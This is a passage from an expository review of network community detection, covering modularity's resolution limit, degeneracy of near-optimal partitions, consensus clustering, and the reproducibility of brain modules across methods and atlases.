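*Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks* (2017) describes a method that samples partitions, typically a thousand, across the whole range of γ instead of choosing a single value. The range runs from the value at which the network forms a single community to the value at which every node is its own community. Evenly spaced values would yield many partitions in which almost every node is its own community, so the method spaces the values by the balance between positive and negative contributions to Q.

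For each pair of nodes, the method computes the share of partitions that put the two in the same module. It compares this with the share expected if one node kept its module and the other were assigned to a module at random, with the module sizes unchanged. A share significantly lower than expected counts as evidence for separating the two nodes, and the method searches for the division that best fits all this evidence. It repeats the procedure inside each group until no significant split remains, which produces a tree of modules within modules.

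The method found no modules in random networks, and it recovered both levels of a clearly nested artificial network almost perfectly. In a human brain network of 998 regions, averaged over five people, it found many nested levels. In a rat brain network of 73 regions, it recovered most of the modules from an earlier analysis and grouped the areas for touch with those for vision and hearing, a grouping the earlier analysis had missed.

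The method often adds intermediate levels that are not there. It also has its own resolution limit, since the smallest module it can detect depends on how many partitions the analyst samples and on the significance level. Results for the real networks were similar at another significance level, but the depth of the tree still depends partly on the settings.

### Very unequal modules

The resolution limit is harder to fix when modules differ greatly in size, because a γ high enough to keep small modules apart can split large ones. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, show that maximizing modularity tends to split large modules as well as merge small ones. When the edges in a large module are placed at random, some groups of nodes are more densely connected by chance, so the best division into halves cuts fewer edges than expected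 under the null model.

Their formulas show how far apart the two requirements can be. For example, a network could consist of two five-node cliques and a random group of 100 nodes with an average degree of 20, with one edge between each pair of groups, for a total of 1,023 edges. The cliques stay separate only if γ is above 4.2. The best division of the random group into halves cuts about 329 edges, while the expected number is 489, so the group stays whole only if γ is below 0.67. No γ meets both conditions, and at γ = 1 the best partition both merges the cliques and splits the random group. Enlarging the rest of the network doesn't help, because the two limits rise in proportion.

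In this case, the Constant Potts Model keeps all three groups intact for any γ between 0.04 and about 0.13. But if the random group has 1,000 nodes and the same average degree, it has one-tenth the edge density. It then splits once γ exceeds about 0.013, while the cliques still merge below 0.04, so no single γ keeps all three groups intact.

Lancichinetti and Fortunato tested this on artificial networks of 10,000 nodes whose modules had between 10 and 1,000 nodes. The modules were well separated, with only 10% or 30% of each node's edges leaving its module. Even so, at every γ at least 10% of the nodes ended up in wrongly merged or split modules. The partitions found by the search had a higher Q than the correct one, so the errors were not due to a poor search.

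The Constant Potts Model also failed on such networks, as did the method of Arenas and colleagues, who had claimed that it works for any distribution of module sizes. Infomap, which has no parameter to tune, found the correct modules throughout. But the tuned methods did better than Infomap when module sizes spanned less than a factor of ten.

Looking inside the modules afterwards cannot reliably repair such a partition, because some modules need dividing and others need joining, and the analyst does not know which. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) similarly warns that a γ suited to small modules can break up large ones, and recommends comparing the result with another method. Lancichinetti and Fortunato suspect that every method that optimises a single score for the whole network, including Infomap, has this problem to some degree, and that methods that examine one neighbourhood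 at a time could avoid it more easily. If they are right, the correct modules of a network may never appear together at any one γ. A realist could still believe that these modules exist, but could not identify them with the partition found at some privileged γ.

### Nested modules

Arenas and colleagues consider the question of which level is best "ill posed". They think networks have structure at several scales and each setting shows one of them. They regard the resolution limit as a feature that helps to reveal this structure. Partitions that last over a long range of settings often have a known meaning, but the others can be informative too. Pozo Montaño and Taboh similarly treat the limit as a reason for cautious interpretation, not as a defect that invalidates modularity.

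Arenas and colleagues simulated an oscillator at every node, with connected oscillators influencing one another, to show that the scales matter for more than the modularity score. Groups of oscillators synchronized before the whole network did, and the groups that lasted for a while matched the partitions that lasted over a range of r. This is good evidence that levels can affect how a network behaves. But these networks were artificial, with the levels built in, so the match does not show that a brain has such levels.

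The resolution limit alone is not evidence that a network has several scales. The pairs in the ring of 24 cliques are not a second level of organisation, because each clique has the same connection to both neighbours, and pairing every clique with its other neighbour gives the same Q. Schaub and Peel (2020) make a similar point in *Hierarchical community structure in networks* with 64 identical cliques of ten nodes. Any two cliques could be swapped without changing the network, so there is no reason to group some of them together, but the nested block model still returned several levels. The model has these levels mainly to help it detect small groups, because inference with the ordinary block model also has a resolution limit.

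Nesting is real when the larger groups affect which nodes are connected. In the usual kind of hierarchy, the chance of an edge between two nodes depends on the smallest group that contains both. In the artificial network with groups of 16 inside groups of 64, for example, each node has 13 edges within its group of 16, 4 to the rest of its group of 64, and 1 to a random node elsewhere. This network has structure at both levels, so an analyst who reports only one describes it incompletely.

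A realist can accept all of this by claiming that the brain has a tree of modules instead of a list, much as a company has departments with teams inside them. Coarse and fine partitions can then differ without conflicting, and there is still an objective answer about which nodes belong together at each level. But there is no longer a single number of modules. The artificial network has 4 at the coarse level, 16 at the fine level, and 20 if both levels are counted.

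In the artificial network, the realist could give priority to the finest level because its modules have no modules inside them, and the answer would be 16. In a real brain, the depth at which the tree stops depends on the amount of data and the method's settings, so the number of modules at the finest level would partly reflect both. Evidence from outside the network could instead favour a particular level. If damage to any one module at a given level impaired a single function, and damage at other levels did not, that level would have a good claim to priority, though the edges alone would not have established it.

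Even a tree of partitions may be too simple. Arenas and colleagues stress that partitions at different scales are in general not nested, so a small module at one setting can straddle two larger ones at another. *Detecting the overlapping and hierarchical community structure of complex networks* (2008) adds that nesting often occurs together with overlap, in which a node belongs to more than one module at the same level. A tree cannot represent either case, because it puts every module inside exactly one larger module and every node in exactly one module per level.

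## Do the best-scoring divisions agree with one another?

Once an analyst has chosen γ, a realist can say that the network's modules are the groups in the highest-scoring partition. Finding that partition is usually impractical, so the analyst uses one with a nearly equal score and assumes that its modules are nearly the same. Good and colleagues showed that this assumption often fails because a network can have a huge number of partitions that score almost equally well but group the nodes differently, a problem called degeneracy.

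### Small penalties and many combinations

If a network has k groups with few edges between them and about equal total degrees, each group has about 1/k of the network's total degree. By the formula for ΔQ, merging two of these groups changes Q by eᵢⱼ/m − 2/k². Since the first term cannot be negative, a wrong merger lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups.

There are also many ways to merge groups. If k groups form a chain, with a single edge from each to the next, a partition can keep or cut each of the k − 1 edges between them. This gives 2^(k−1) partitions, or 524,288 for 20 groups. This is the minimum for a connected network, which can't have fewer edges between its groups. If every group has edges to every other, any combination of groups can be merged, and the number of partitions is the kth Bell number, about 52 trillion for 20 groups.

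Not all of these partitions score well. Putting the whole network in a single module gives a Q of 0, because the penalties add up. But the chain of 20 has more than 10,000 partitions even if groups are merged only in pairs of neighbours. Each has at most ten mergers, so none scores more than 0.05 below the partition with all groups separate.

The problem gets worse as networks become more modular. Going from 20 groups to 40 cuts the maximum penalty for a merger to a quarter and multiplies the minimum number of combinations by about a million. Massen and Doye had earlier concluded that modular networks have a clear peak in Q around the best partition. Good and colleagues reply that this is true only in a relative sense, because high-scoring partitions are a tiny fraction of all partitions but still enormous in number.

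Nested modules, which brains appear to have, can be even harder to tell apart. Suppose one module consists of subgroups a and b, and another of c and d. An alternative partition puts a with c and b with d. If the subgroups have equal total degrees, the null-model terms cancel, and Q changes by only

ΔQ = [(e_ac + e_bd) − (e_ab + e_cd)]/m

In a network of 1,000 edges, 5 edges join group a to group b and 5 join c to d, while 4 join a to c and 4 join b to d. The correct partition puts a with b and c with d. Putting a with c and b with d instead lowers the modularity score by just 0.002, although neither of the resulting modules matches a correct one.

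Changing the resolution parameter γ does not solve the problem. Raising γ above 1 increases the penalty for merging modules, which reduces degeneracy somewhat, but for any fixed γ there are networks in which degeneracy is severe. Good and colleagues expect other scores to behave similarly.

### Counting the near-ties in a ring

Some of these partitions can be counted exactly in the ring of 24 five-node cliques. At γ = 1, because of the resolution limit, merging two neighbouring cliques raises Q by 1/264 − 2/576, or about 0.0003. The table covers partitions in which each clique either stands alone or joins one neighbour.

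| Pairs of cliques merged | Modules | Number of partitions | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 | 0.8674 |
| 4 | 20 | 5,814 | 0.8687 |
| 7 | 17 | 27,456 | 0.8696 |
| 10 | 14 | 1,716 | 0.8706 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 0.8712 |

Including the rows left out of the table, there are 103,682 such partitions, all with a Q between 0.8674 and 0.8712. They have from 12 to 24 modules, and all 27,456 partitions with 17 modules have the same Q.

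The two best partitions of the ring also tie exactly, and they have no module in common. One joins clique 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, while the other joins 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and finally 24 with 1, so every pair of neighbouring cliques is joined in one partition and separated in the other. Yet their adjusted Rand index is 0.40, well above the level of unrelated partitions, because neither splits a clique. The other 103,680 partitions also keep the five nodes of each clique together, and all of them differ only in which cliques they join.

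Good and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled 997 partitions of this ring with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck. The high-scoring partitions grouped whole cliques in various ways, while every low-scoring partition split many cliques.

### A bacterium's metabolic network

Because the ring is artificial and its symmetry guarantees ties, Good and colleagues also examined the metabolic networks of three bacteria. The largest connected part of the *Treponema pallidum* network has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. This bacterium causes syphilis.

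High-scoring partitions of the bacterium's network disagree about its large modules as well as its small ones, which makes degeneracy a bigger problem than if they differed only in the small ones. Good and colleagues tested this by keeping the nine largest modules of each partition and merging all the others into one group. This should have made the partitions much more alike if they disagreed mainly about small modules, but the average variation of information between them fell by only 0.05%. It fell by 13% in a random network with the same degrees and no real modules, so small modules accounted for more of the disagreement there than in the bacterium's network.

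The figure of 0.05% would be less striking if most partitions had only about ten modules, because there would be little to merge. In a harsher and more convincing version of the test, the average distance stayed at or above half its original value until only the two largest modules remained separate, so almost half of the disagreement was about those two.

These partitions came from simulated annealing, and Louvain gave a narrower range of results on the same network. For example, the average number of edges per node inside modules had a standard deviation of 0.095 across Louvain partitions, against 0.223 across annealing partitions. Louvain is designed to find a high-scoring partition quickly, not to sample such partitions evenly. This is a problem for brain studies that run Louvain a hundred times and take agreement between the runs as reassurance. The runs may agree because Louvain repeatedly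 finds partitions from the same small part of a much more varied set.

### Exact optima

Aref and colleagues blame the algorithms rather than modularity. For each of their 80 networks, they found the maximum Q and every partition that reaches it. In 89% of the networks, only one partition did. Where several partitions tied, they were usually almost identical. One protein network had four best partitions, each with 29 modules, that differed only in where they placed two proteins. The only clear exception was a network of neighbouring US states, whose two best partitions had an adjusted mutual information of 0.34 because one merges five modules of the other.

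The heuristics did much worse, finding an optimal partition for only 19.4% of the networks on average. Their other partitions were often quite different from any optimum, and even some with more than 95% of the maximum Q had little in common with the best one. Aref and colleagues conclude that the many conflicting partitions in the literature may come from a failure to maximise modularity, and they recommend exact or approximate optimisation where feasible. Aref and Mostajabdaveh (2023), in *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms*, report that newer methods succeeded more often, with rates of 68.7% for graph neural networks and 82.3% for an approximate version of the Bayan algorithm. But high-scoring partitions below the maximum still differed substantially from the best ones.

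These findings are compatible with those of Good and colleagues, who were mostly concerned with near-ties, not exact ties. The findings show that a realist who defines modules by the highest Q will usually get one answer for a small network, but they are much weaker evidence that the modules in that answer are real. Twenty of the 80 networks were random graphs, and only about nine of the 80 had more than one best partition, so at least eleven of the random graphs must have had a unique best partition too.

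The gap in score between the best partition and another can also be far smaller than the effect of errors in the data. In the network of Facebook friends, the partition with 28 modules scored only 0.0000005 higher than the one with 13. If the data missed a single friendship that falls inside a module in one partition but between modules in the other, the gap would change by roughly 1/m, where m is the number of edges. For networks as small as these 80, that is about 0.0004 or more, hundreds of times the gap itself. Brain networks usually contain many more errors than one missing edge.

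### Stable cores and ambiguous nodes

Some recent work describes the whole set of partitions that an algorithm returns instead of picking the right one. Morea and De Stefano (2025), in *A comprehensive framework for solution space exploration in community detection*, run an algorithm repeatedly, shuffling the order of the nodes before each run, and estimate each partition's probability from how often it appears. They stop when these estimates are precise enough, when one partition is clearly ahead, or after 50 runs. They classify the results into five types: a single partition, one dominant partition with some alternatives, several about equally likely partitions, many rare partitions, or no valid partition.

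The estimates are probabilities of what the algorithm will return. Estimating the probability that a partition is correct would require a statistical model of the network.

Shuffling the nodes affects which divisions Louvain finds. One test network has four cliques of five nodes and a central node with an edge to each clique. By symmetry, the central node fits equally well in any of the cliques. Yet when the nodes were always in the same order, Louvain assigned it to one clique much more often than to the others over 1,000 runs. An analyst could easily have mistaken this for a stable finding. Shuffling the nodes reduced the bias.

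Morea and De Stefano also tried several algorithms on a network of 648 organisations that collaborate on EU-funded hydrogen projects. Louvain returned a different partition in each of 29 runs. Infomap mostly returned two partitions, about equally often. Leiden never returned a valid one, since all of its partitions had more edges between modules than inside them. Walktrap, which merges groups that short random walks tend to connect, gave the same partition every time. Morea and De Stefano consider a single run defensible for Walktrap, but the algorithm involves no random choices, so its consistency is hardly evidence that the network has one clear division. Good and colleagues warn that an algorithm that always returns the same answer hides how many others there are.

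Partitions may differ in where they place only a few nodes. *Partition Space Maps for Community Detection* (Morea, 2026) gives a minimal example, the two joined triangles with a seventh node in the middle of the bridge. Of its 877 possible partitions, two tie for the highest Q, at 0.3672. Both keep the triangles apart, and they differ only in which triangle gets the middle node. Leaving that node on its own gives a Q of 0.3516. Because the middle node really is between the two triangles, it would be misleading to say that the best partitions disagree about the network's modules.

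Morea uses the same idea to search larger networks in *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection* (2026). The method repeats Louvain runs until new partitions become rare, then calculates, for each pair of nodes, the share of runs that put the two in the same module. Nodes that are consistently grouped together form a stable core, and the rest are "fuzzy". The method holds the core fixed and tries the possible assignments of the fuzzy nodes, which is feasible because there are usually few of them.

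On a noisy ring of 50 cliques and a real collaboration network, this method found many high-scoring partitions that Louvain had missed, some with a higher Q than Louvain's average. In the collaboration network, the best of them had a higher Q than every Louvain run. So even a long series of runs that has stopped producing new partitions may not have found the best one. The method can also miss good partitions, because it takes the core from the Louvain runs and never breaks it up. If all the runs share a mistake, the search cannot correct it.

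### Rounding the edge weights

In a weighted network, the number of partitions with the same modularity (Q) also depends on how precisely the edge weights are recorded. Morea repeated the analysis of the collaboration network with the weights rounded to two decimals and to three. Many different partitions had exactly the same Q with two decimals, but with three, some of them differed by around 0.00001 and could be ranked.

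The weights in a brain network are estimates, such as correlations between noisy signals, but software stores them to many decimals, which makes exact ties between partitions very unlikely. A single best partition may therefore reflect only noise in the last decimals. If the data are accurate only to two decimals, for example, a ranking that depends on the third is an artefact, and so is any unique best partition that results from it. A quick check is to repeat the analysis with the weights rounded to their real precision.

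### Choosing a representative partition

Many studies need a single partition, even if there are thousands of good ones. The simplest choice is the one with the highest Q. Grassetti and Mastrandrea (2026), in *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy*, suggest taking the most typical one instead. Their method, STAR, runs Louvain many times and computes the adjusted Rand index between each pair of resulting partitions. It picks the partition with the highest total similarity to all the others, and uses Q only to break ties.

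They tested STAR on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes with known modules. When the modules were well separated, the method of choosing a partition hardly mattered. As the modules became more blurred, STAR's choice was closer to the true modules than either the partition with the highest Q or the one that came up most often. Using 50 runs instead of 150 made almost no difference.

In a network of trade between 193 countries, STAR selected a partition with a Q of 0.2649 rather than the highest-scoring one, which had a Q of 0.2720. The selected partition matched known trading regions better, while the highest-scoring one lumped many African economies into a single block. For 93 companies in the FTSE 100, a British share index, STAR selected four modules (Q = 0.3654) rather than five (Q = 0.3741), and the four matched industrial sectors better. These comparisons are less convincing than the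 artificial tests because Grassetti and Mastrandrea judged the fit after seeing the results, but they illustrate how a difference of less than 0.01 in Q can change the number of modules.

STAR also works for networks whose weights can be negative, such as correlations between brain regions. Its main weakness is that the most typical partition can still be arbitrary. If the runs returned only the two best partitions of the ring of 24 cliques, they would be equally typical and have the same Q, so neither criterion could separate them.

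### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering combines the partitions into a new one. The version described by Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, has five steps:

1. Run a community detection algorithm many times on the network.
2. For every two nodes, calculate the share of the partitions that put them in the same module. These shares form the consensus matrix.
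3. Set all shares below a chosen threshold to zero.
4. Treat the matrix as a new weighted network, with the shares as edge weights, and run the same algorithm on it the same number of times.
5. If all the new partitions are identical, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the new partitions.

One round is typically enough for stable results. The method works because the new network has a clearer structure than the original. Strong edges connect nodes that nearly always share a module, even if they had no edge before, and edges that cross module boundaries weaken or disappear.

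When the input is the two best partitions of the ring of 24 cliques, pairs of nodes in the same clique have a share of 1, pairs in neighbouring cliques have a share of 0.5, and all other pairs have a share of 0. A threshold of 0.6 removes the connections between cliques, leaving 24 separate cliques that any algorithm will identify. The consensus has a lower Q than either input partition, but it consists of exactly the groups on which they agree and avoids the resolution limit. Lancichinetti and Fortunato give a similar argument for cliques joined at random.

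With a threshold of 0.4, however, the connections between neighbouring cliques remain. Two neighbouring cliques are now joined by 25 connections of weight 0.5, which together are far stronger than the single edge in the original ring. Maximising Q on the new network then joins the cliques into groups larger than pairs. The same two partitions can therefore lead to 24 modules or fewer than 12, depending on the threshold.

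In tests on artificial networks of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes, the consensus was closer to the true modules than the individual partitions were on average. About 50 runs were enough. The best threshold depended on the algorithm. It was low for Louvain, between 0.5 and 0.7 for simulated annealing, and fairly high for an older greedy method. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found these thresholds by comparing the results with the known modules, which isn't possible for a brain because its true modules are unknown.

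A consensus can also waste information or mislead when the partitions are incompatible, as Calatayud, Bernardo-Madrid and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploring the solution landscape enables more reliable network community detection*. Ignoring the partitions' scores makes this worse, because many poor partitions can outweigh a few good ones. Calatayud and colleagues recommend looking at how the partitions cluster before combining any.

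### Agreement about false modules

Some researchers hoped that consensus clustering would also solve the problem of spurious modules in random networks. If a network has no real modules, different runs should produce unrelated partitions, and the lack of consensus would reveal that the modules are not real. Morea and De Stefano expect this of random graphs, and treat many dissimilar partitions as a possible sign that a network has no credible modules.

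Peixoto objects that agreement between partitions cannot show that their modules are real. He generated a small random network, combined 100,000 partitions of it from modularity maximisation, and found substantial agreement among them. Nothing in the consensus clearly indicated that the network was random. The runs can agree because they all analyse the same network and can all find the same chance clusters of edges. A different random network would have its chance clusters elsewhere.

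The results of Aref and colleagues support this objection, since exact algorithms would agree perfectly on a random graph with a unique best partition. Disagreement is also inconclusive, because the ring of 24 cliques has obvious structure and a vast number of conflicting partitions. Consensus clustering helps address how much partitions vary, but determining whether their modules are real requires a statistical model or a comparison with other data.

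### Counting cores instead of modules

A realist could respond to degeneracy by counting stable cores, the groups of nodes that stay together in all high-scoring partitions. By this count, the ring of cliques has 24 parts and the seven-node network has two, with one node in between. This is a sensible way to summarize what the best partitions agree on. For a brain, it would support claims such as "these two visual regions belong together" much better than any single partition could.

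It is harder to use stable cores to count the parts of a whole brain. A core depends on how much agreement the analyst requires, since a group that stays together in 70% of partitions is one core at one threshold and several smaller cores at a higher one. It also depends on which partitions the search sampled, and Louvain samples them unevenly. Since random networks can have stable cores too, the analyst would have to compare the number and size of the brain's cores with those in randomised copies of the network. The analyst would also have to interpret the nodes outside every core. Their position may be ambiguous only because the data are noisy, but they may also be like the connector nodes described by Bertolero and colleagues, which could be important because they have many links to different modules.

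## Do brain modules survive a change of method?

Stable cores summarise the good partitions of one network, but researchers first have to turn a brain scan into a network. Each decision they make in doing so can move regions between modules or change the number of modules. If the modules are real parts of the brain, most of them should reappear when another laboratory makes different but equally reasonable decisions.

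### From a scan to a list of modules

The first decision is how to divide the brain into nodes. A review of 106 clinical studies, *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, found at least 50 ways to do this, with anywhere from 10 to 67,632 nodes. The most common number was 90, used in a quarter of the studies. The number of nodes matters because of the resolution limit. By Kumpula and colleagues' rule, the smallest module that stays separate at γ = 1 has very roughly √N nodes. With 90 nodes that is about 9, or a tenth of the brain, but with 1,088 nodes it is about 33, or 3% of the brain. Two laboratories could therefore find different numbers of modules in the same person just because one used smaller regions. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* cites evidence that the choice of regions also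 affects how much networks vary between people and within one person.

The edges in a brain network can represent nerve fibres or correlations in activity between regions. Modules found from fibres are more spatially compact than modules found from activity. Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework*, attribute this to the material and energy that long fibres require. Correlations between distant regions don't have this requirement. Researchers who use activity to define edges must also choose how to measure the relation between two regions. Most use the Pearson correlation by default, but Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, compared 239 possible statistics.

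Almost every pair of regions has some correlation, so researchers usually delete the weak ones. A stricter threshold leaves a sparser network, and sparse networks reach a higher Q even when they are random. *Brain-computer-interface-based intervention increases brain functional segregation in cognitively normal older adults* computes its network measures at every density from 10% to 40%, in steps of 1%, and combines the results instead of relying on a single threshold. Some researchers keep the weights of the remaining edges, and others set them all to 1. In the clinical review, 45% of studies used weighted networks, 40% used unweighted ones and 12% used both.

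Some correlations are negative, meaning that one region tends to be less active when the other is more active. The study of older adults sets them to zero. *Mapping the Voxel-Wise Effective Connectome in Resting State fMRI* drops the minus sign, and *Brain-environment alignment during movie watching predicts fluid intelligence and affective function* uses a version of Q that scores positive and negative edges separately. Suppose there are four regions, where a and b have a correlation of 0.6, as do c and d, and every other pair has a correlation of −0.5. With the negative values set to zero, the best partition is {a, b} and {c, d}, with a Q of 0.5. Separate scoring gives the same two modules. But with the minus signs dropped, the best partition puts all four regions in one module, because the regions that opposed each other now look strongly connected.

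The usual null model ignores distance. Betzel describes a further problem with using it for activity networks, where correlations constrain one another. If a and b have a correlation of 0.9, and so do b and c, then a and c must have a correlation of at least 0.62. The null model ignores this constraint, so tightly correlated trios can seem more surprising than they are. Alternatives include a null model that preserves fibre lengths and one that expects the same correlation between every pair of regions.

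Researchers must also choose the resolution parameter γ, and the best value can depend on the study's purpose. *Network topology of symbolic and nonsymbolic number comparison* set it to 2.45 because this gave the best balance between regions that changed modules between tasks and regions that did not. The paper acknowledges that other values would have given a different number of modules, and that a study of what the tasks have in common might need a different rule for choosing γ.

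Researchers must then choose an algorithm. *Poorer Physical Function Is Associated With Elevated Spatial Entropy* gives three reasons for its choice: the group had used the algorithm for years, it finishes within a day, and it reliably finds known modules such as the default-mode network. The last reason makes sense for a study that needs a map of familiar networks. But if researchers prefer algorithms that find the default-mode network, its repeated appearance across studies is weaker evidence for that module than it seems.

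In a study of many people, averaging their networks and dividing the average can give different modules from dividing each person's network and combining the partitions. Suppose that, among regions a, b and c, the first person has an edge only between a and b, the second only between b and c, and the third only between a and c. The average network connects all three regions equally, so maximising Q puts them in one module, even though no one in the group has that module. If each person's network is divided first, each pair of regions shares a module in only one person out of three, so a majority rule keeps all three regions apart. The choice of method matters for real data because individuals have stable features of their own, as Gratton and colleagues found.

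### Six methods on the same children

The largest comparison of algorithms is *Community detection in the human connectome*, by Brooks, Jones and colleagues (2024). They used resting fMRI scans of 5,251 children, with a median age of ten, from a large American study of adolescent development. They divided each brain into 1,088 regions, removed weak correlations, and applied six methods to the same networks. One was Newman and Girvan's edge-removal algorithm. Another, Ricci flow, gives each edge a length, repeatedly shortens edges between nodes with similar neighbours while stretching the others, and finally cuts the longest. For 3,820 of the children, they repeated the analysis on a second five-minute scan. The last column of the table gives the adjusted Rand index between the modules from the two scans.

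| Method | Median number of modules (range) | Median Q | Agreement between scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge removal | 5 (2–22) | 0.522 | 0.28 |
| Louvain | 6 (2–17) | 0.534 | 0.34 |
| Infomap | 18 (2–47) | 0.467 | 0.27 |
| Ricci flow | 42 (2–103) | 0.298 | 0.15 |
| Block model | 48 (9–87) | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| Nested block model | 89 (10–124) | 0.126 | 0.17 |

The typical number of modules ranges from 5 to 89, depending on the method. On the first scan, Louvain's modules had a median adjusted Rand index of 0.61 with those from edge removal, 0.12 with those from the block model and 0.06 with those from the nested block model.

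The last two values make the agreement look worse than it is, because the index is lower when one partition is finer than the other. Even if 89 equal groups fitted perfectly inside 6 equal modules, the index would be only about 0.10. For 48 groups, it would be about 0.19. The low scores are therefore compatible with fine groups that mostly fall within the coarse modules, and they reflect the number of modules more than which regions belong together.

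Each method found similar numbers of modules in both scans of the same child, so differences in fineness cannot explain why the modules from the two scans agreed poorly. Louvain did best but scored only 0.34, well below its agreement with edge removal on a single scan. Among methods that search for similar structure, a new scan changes the modules more than a new algorithm does. This is probably partly because five minutes of data is too little. Gratton and colleagues found very little day-to-day variation when they had a lot of data from each person.

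Brooks and colleagues tested the methods' accuracy on 5,338 artificial networks with known modules and properties based on the children's brains. When nodes had less than about 14% of their edges outside their own module, Louvain, edge removal and both block models recovered the modules almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index above 0.95. As more edges crossed between modules, the block models were the most accurate. They conclude that block models may be the most reliable choice, but acknowledge that they generated the networks with a process similar to a block model, which may have favoured these methods.

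The artificial networks also make the results for real brains more puzzling. Judging by the modules that edge removal found, the median child had about 14% of edges between modules, close to the range in which Louvain and the block models all succeed. If the children's networks were like the artificial ones, these methods should have agreed closely. The block models don't always find dozens of groups either, since both found a median of 6 in the artificial networks, where the true median was 7. Real brain networks must therefore differ from the artificial ones in some way that affects these methods. They may have real modules at a finer level, or the constraints among correlations may create small clumps that a block model counts as groups because it treats edges as independent.

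Brooks and colleagues call the large numbers of modules potentially implausible because earlier research on young people found few, and they suggest limiting how many the block model can find. A limit might produce more useful partitions, but the resulting number could no longer independently support the earlier findings.

The choice of method also affected some links between modularity and behaviour. Children's modularity scores were associated with their performance on a list-sorting test of working memory under every method tested except the nested block model. Performance on a card-sorting task was associated with modularity only under the two block models. The block models' finer groups do not fully explain the card-sorting result, since Ricci flow also finds many groups and showed no such link. Other associations were more robust. For example, modularity was related to body mass index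 on both scans under all five methods for which Brooks and colleagues report this analysis. These associations concern how modular a child's brain is overall, so they can hold across methods that divide the brain into different modules.

### Seven networks or seventeen

*The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (Yeo, Krienen and colleagues, 2011) presents a widely used map of the cortex in two versions, one with 7 networks and one with 17. Both come from the same scans of 1,000 young adults at rest.

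They described each of 18,715 points on the cortex by its correlations with 1,175 regions spread evenly over the surface. They kept the strongest 10% of each person's correlations, then averaged across people before dividing the cortex into groups. Their algorithm grouped points with similar correlation profiles, rather than looking for groups with dense internal connections, and required the number of groups to be set in advance.

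To choose the number of networks, Yeo and colleagues repeatedly split the points at random into two halves, grouped each half separately, and checked how well one half's grouping predicted the other's. The predictions generally got worse as the number of networks rose, but they were better at 7, 10, 12 and 17 than at neighbouring numbers. They picked 7 as a coarse division and 17 as a fine one, to cover a broad range. They write that they do not know whether a single correct number exists, and that their conclusions do not depend on one.

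Stability of this kind is a good reason to prefer 7 to 8, but it doesn't show that the cortex has 7 separate parts. If points fill a long rectangle evenly, an algorithm set to find two groups will cut it across the middle every time, though there is no gap there. The cortex is less uniform than this. Yeo and colleagues found that connectivity often changes abruptly at the boundaries between networks in association cortex, the areas beyond those that handle the senses and movement. The boundaries may therefore be real in many places, even though the data do not favour one number of networks.

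### Modules that share regions

All these methods put each region in exactly one module. If a region belongs to two modules, a strict partition misplaces it and may even merge the two. Bryant, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking overlapping community detection methods for applications in human connectomics*, dropped this requirement. They built a fibre network of the right hemisphere from diffusion scans of 973 people, using an atlas with 180 regions. They kept only the edges whose strength varied least between people. This left one region in the orbitofrontal cortex with no edges, so they excluded it.

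Since nobody knows the true modules, they generated 1,000 artificial networks resembling this one, with known overlapping modules, and tested 22 combinations of algorithms and settings. They scored each combination with a version of NMI that allows overlap. The best algorithm was OSLOM, which adds neighbouring nodes to a group or removes them depending on whether the group is denser than expected by chance. Its median score was between 0.82 and 0.84 under most settings. Louvain, which cannot return overlapping modules, scored 0.65, better than many of the algorithms that can. An overlapping version of Infomap scored only 0.10, which suggests that an algorithm that does well on one kind of artificial network may not do well on another.

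In the real network, OSLOM found seven modules and 15 regions that belonged to more than one of them. These shared regions tended to lie higher in the cortical hierarchy, which runs from regions for sensing and movement to regions that combine many kinds of information. This would be expected if the shared regions link specialised systems. The tests on artificial networks suggest that OSLOM rarely reports a false overlap but misses many true ones, so there may be more than 15 shared regions.

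The comparison cannot show that brain modules overlap, because Bryant and colleagues made 10% to 20% of nodes overlap in every artificial network. The result for the real network also depends on the random numbers OSLOM starts with. Bryant and colleagues ran it with 100 different starting values and chose the most typical result among those with modules of 10 to 60 regions. Its average similarity to the others was 0.64, so even this result differed considerably from them. On the same network, Louvain gave six modules at γ = 1, and they raised γ to 1.5 to get seven.

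Bryant and colleagues report substantial overlap between the seven fibre modules and the seven activity networks of Yeo and colleagues, but the two lists differ. Both include visual, somatomotor (touch and movement) and limbic groups. The fibre modules also include one for the insula and one for the frontal pole, whereas the activity networks include default-mode, executive control and dorsal attention networks, none of which is a separate module in the fibre division.

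Betzel, Medaglia and Bassett used block models, which relax the definition of a module in another way, and found groups that maximising Q would miss. Some disagreement between methods may therefore come from parts of the brain whose wiring is organised but not modular.

### Where brain atlases agree

Most researchers use a published atlas rather than computing new modules for every study, so disagreements between atlases affect how they describe their results. In *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results*, Kong, Spreng and colleagues (2025) compared 16 widely used atlases, which contain 7 to 25 networks each and 230 in total. They computed the Dice coefficient for every pair of networks. This is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical maps. They then sorted the 230 networks into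 15 clusters, matching the average number of networks per atlas, and checked which clusters had a consistent location and name.

Visual, somatomotor and default networks recurred in most atlases. A frontoparietal network also appeared in much the same place, though its name varied between "frontoparietal", "control" and "central executive". Agreement was much weaker for other networks. One cluster, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, was named "control", "salience" or "medial parietal memory", depending on the atlas. In four atlases, networks called "salience" covered largely different parts of the brain.

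Even atlases with the same number of networks can disagree. Kong and colleagues compared the 17-network atlas of Yeo and colleagues with another 17-network atlas. The visual networks matched well. But the other atlas's auditory network corresponded to part of the somatomotor system in the Yeo atlas, and its parietal memory network corresponded to part of the control system. One of the Yeo atlas's limbic networks had no counterpart.

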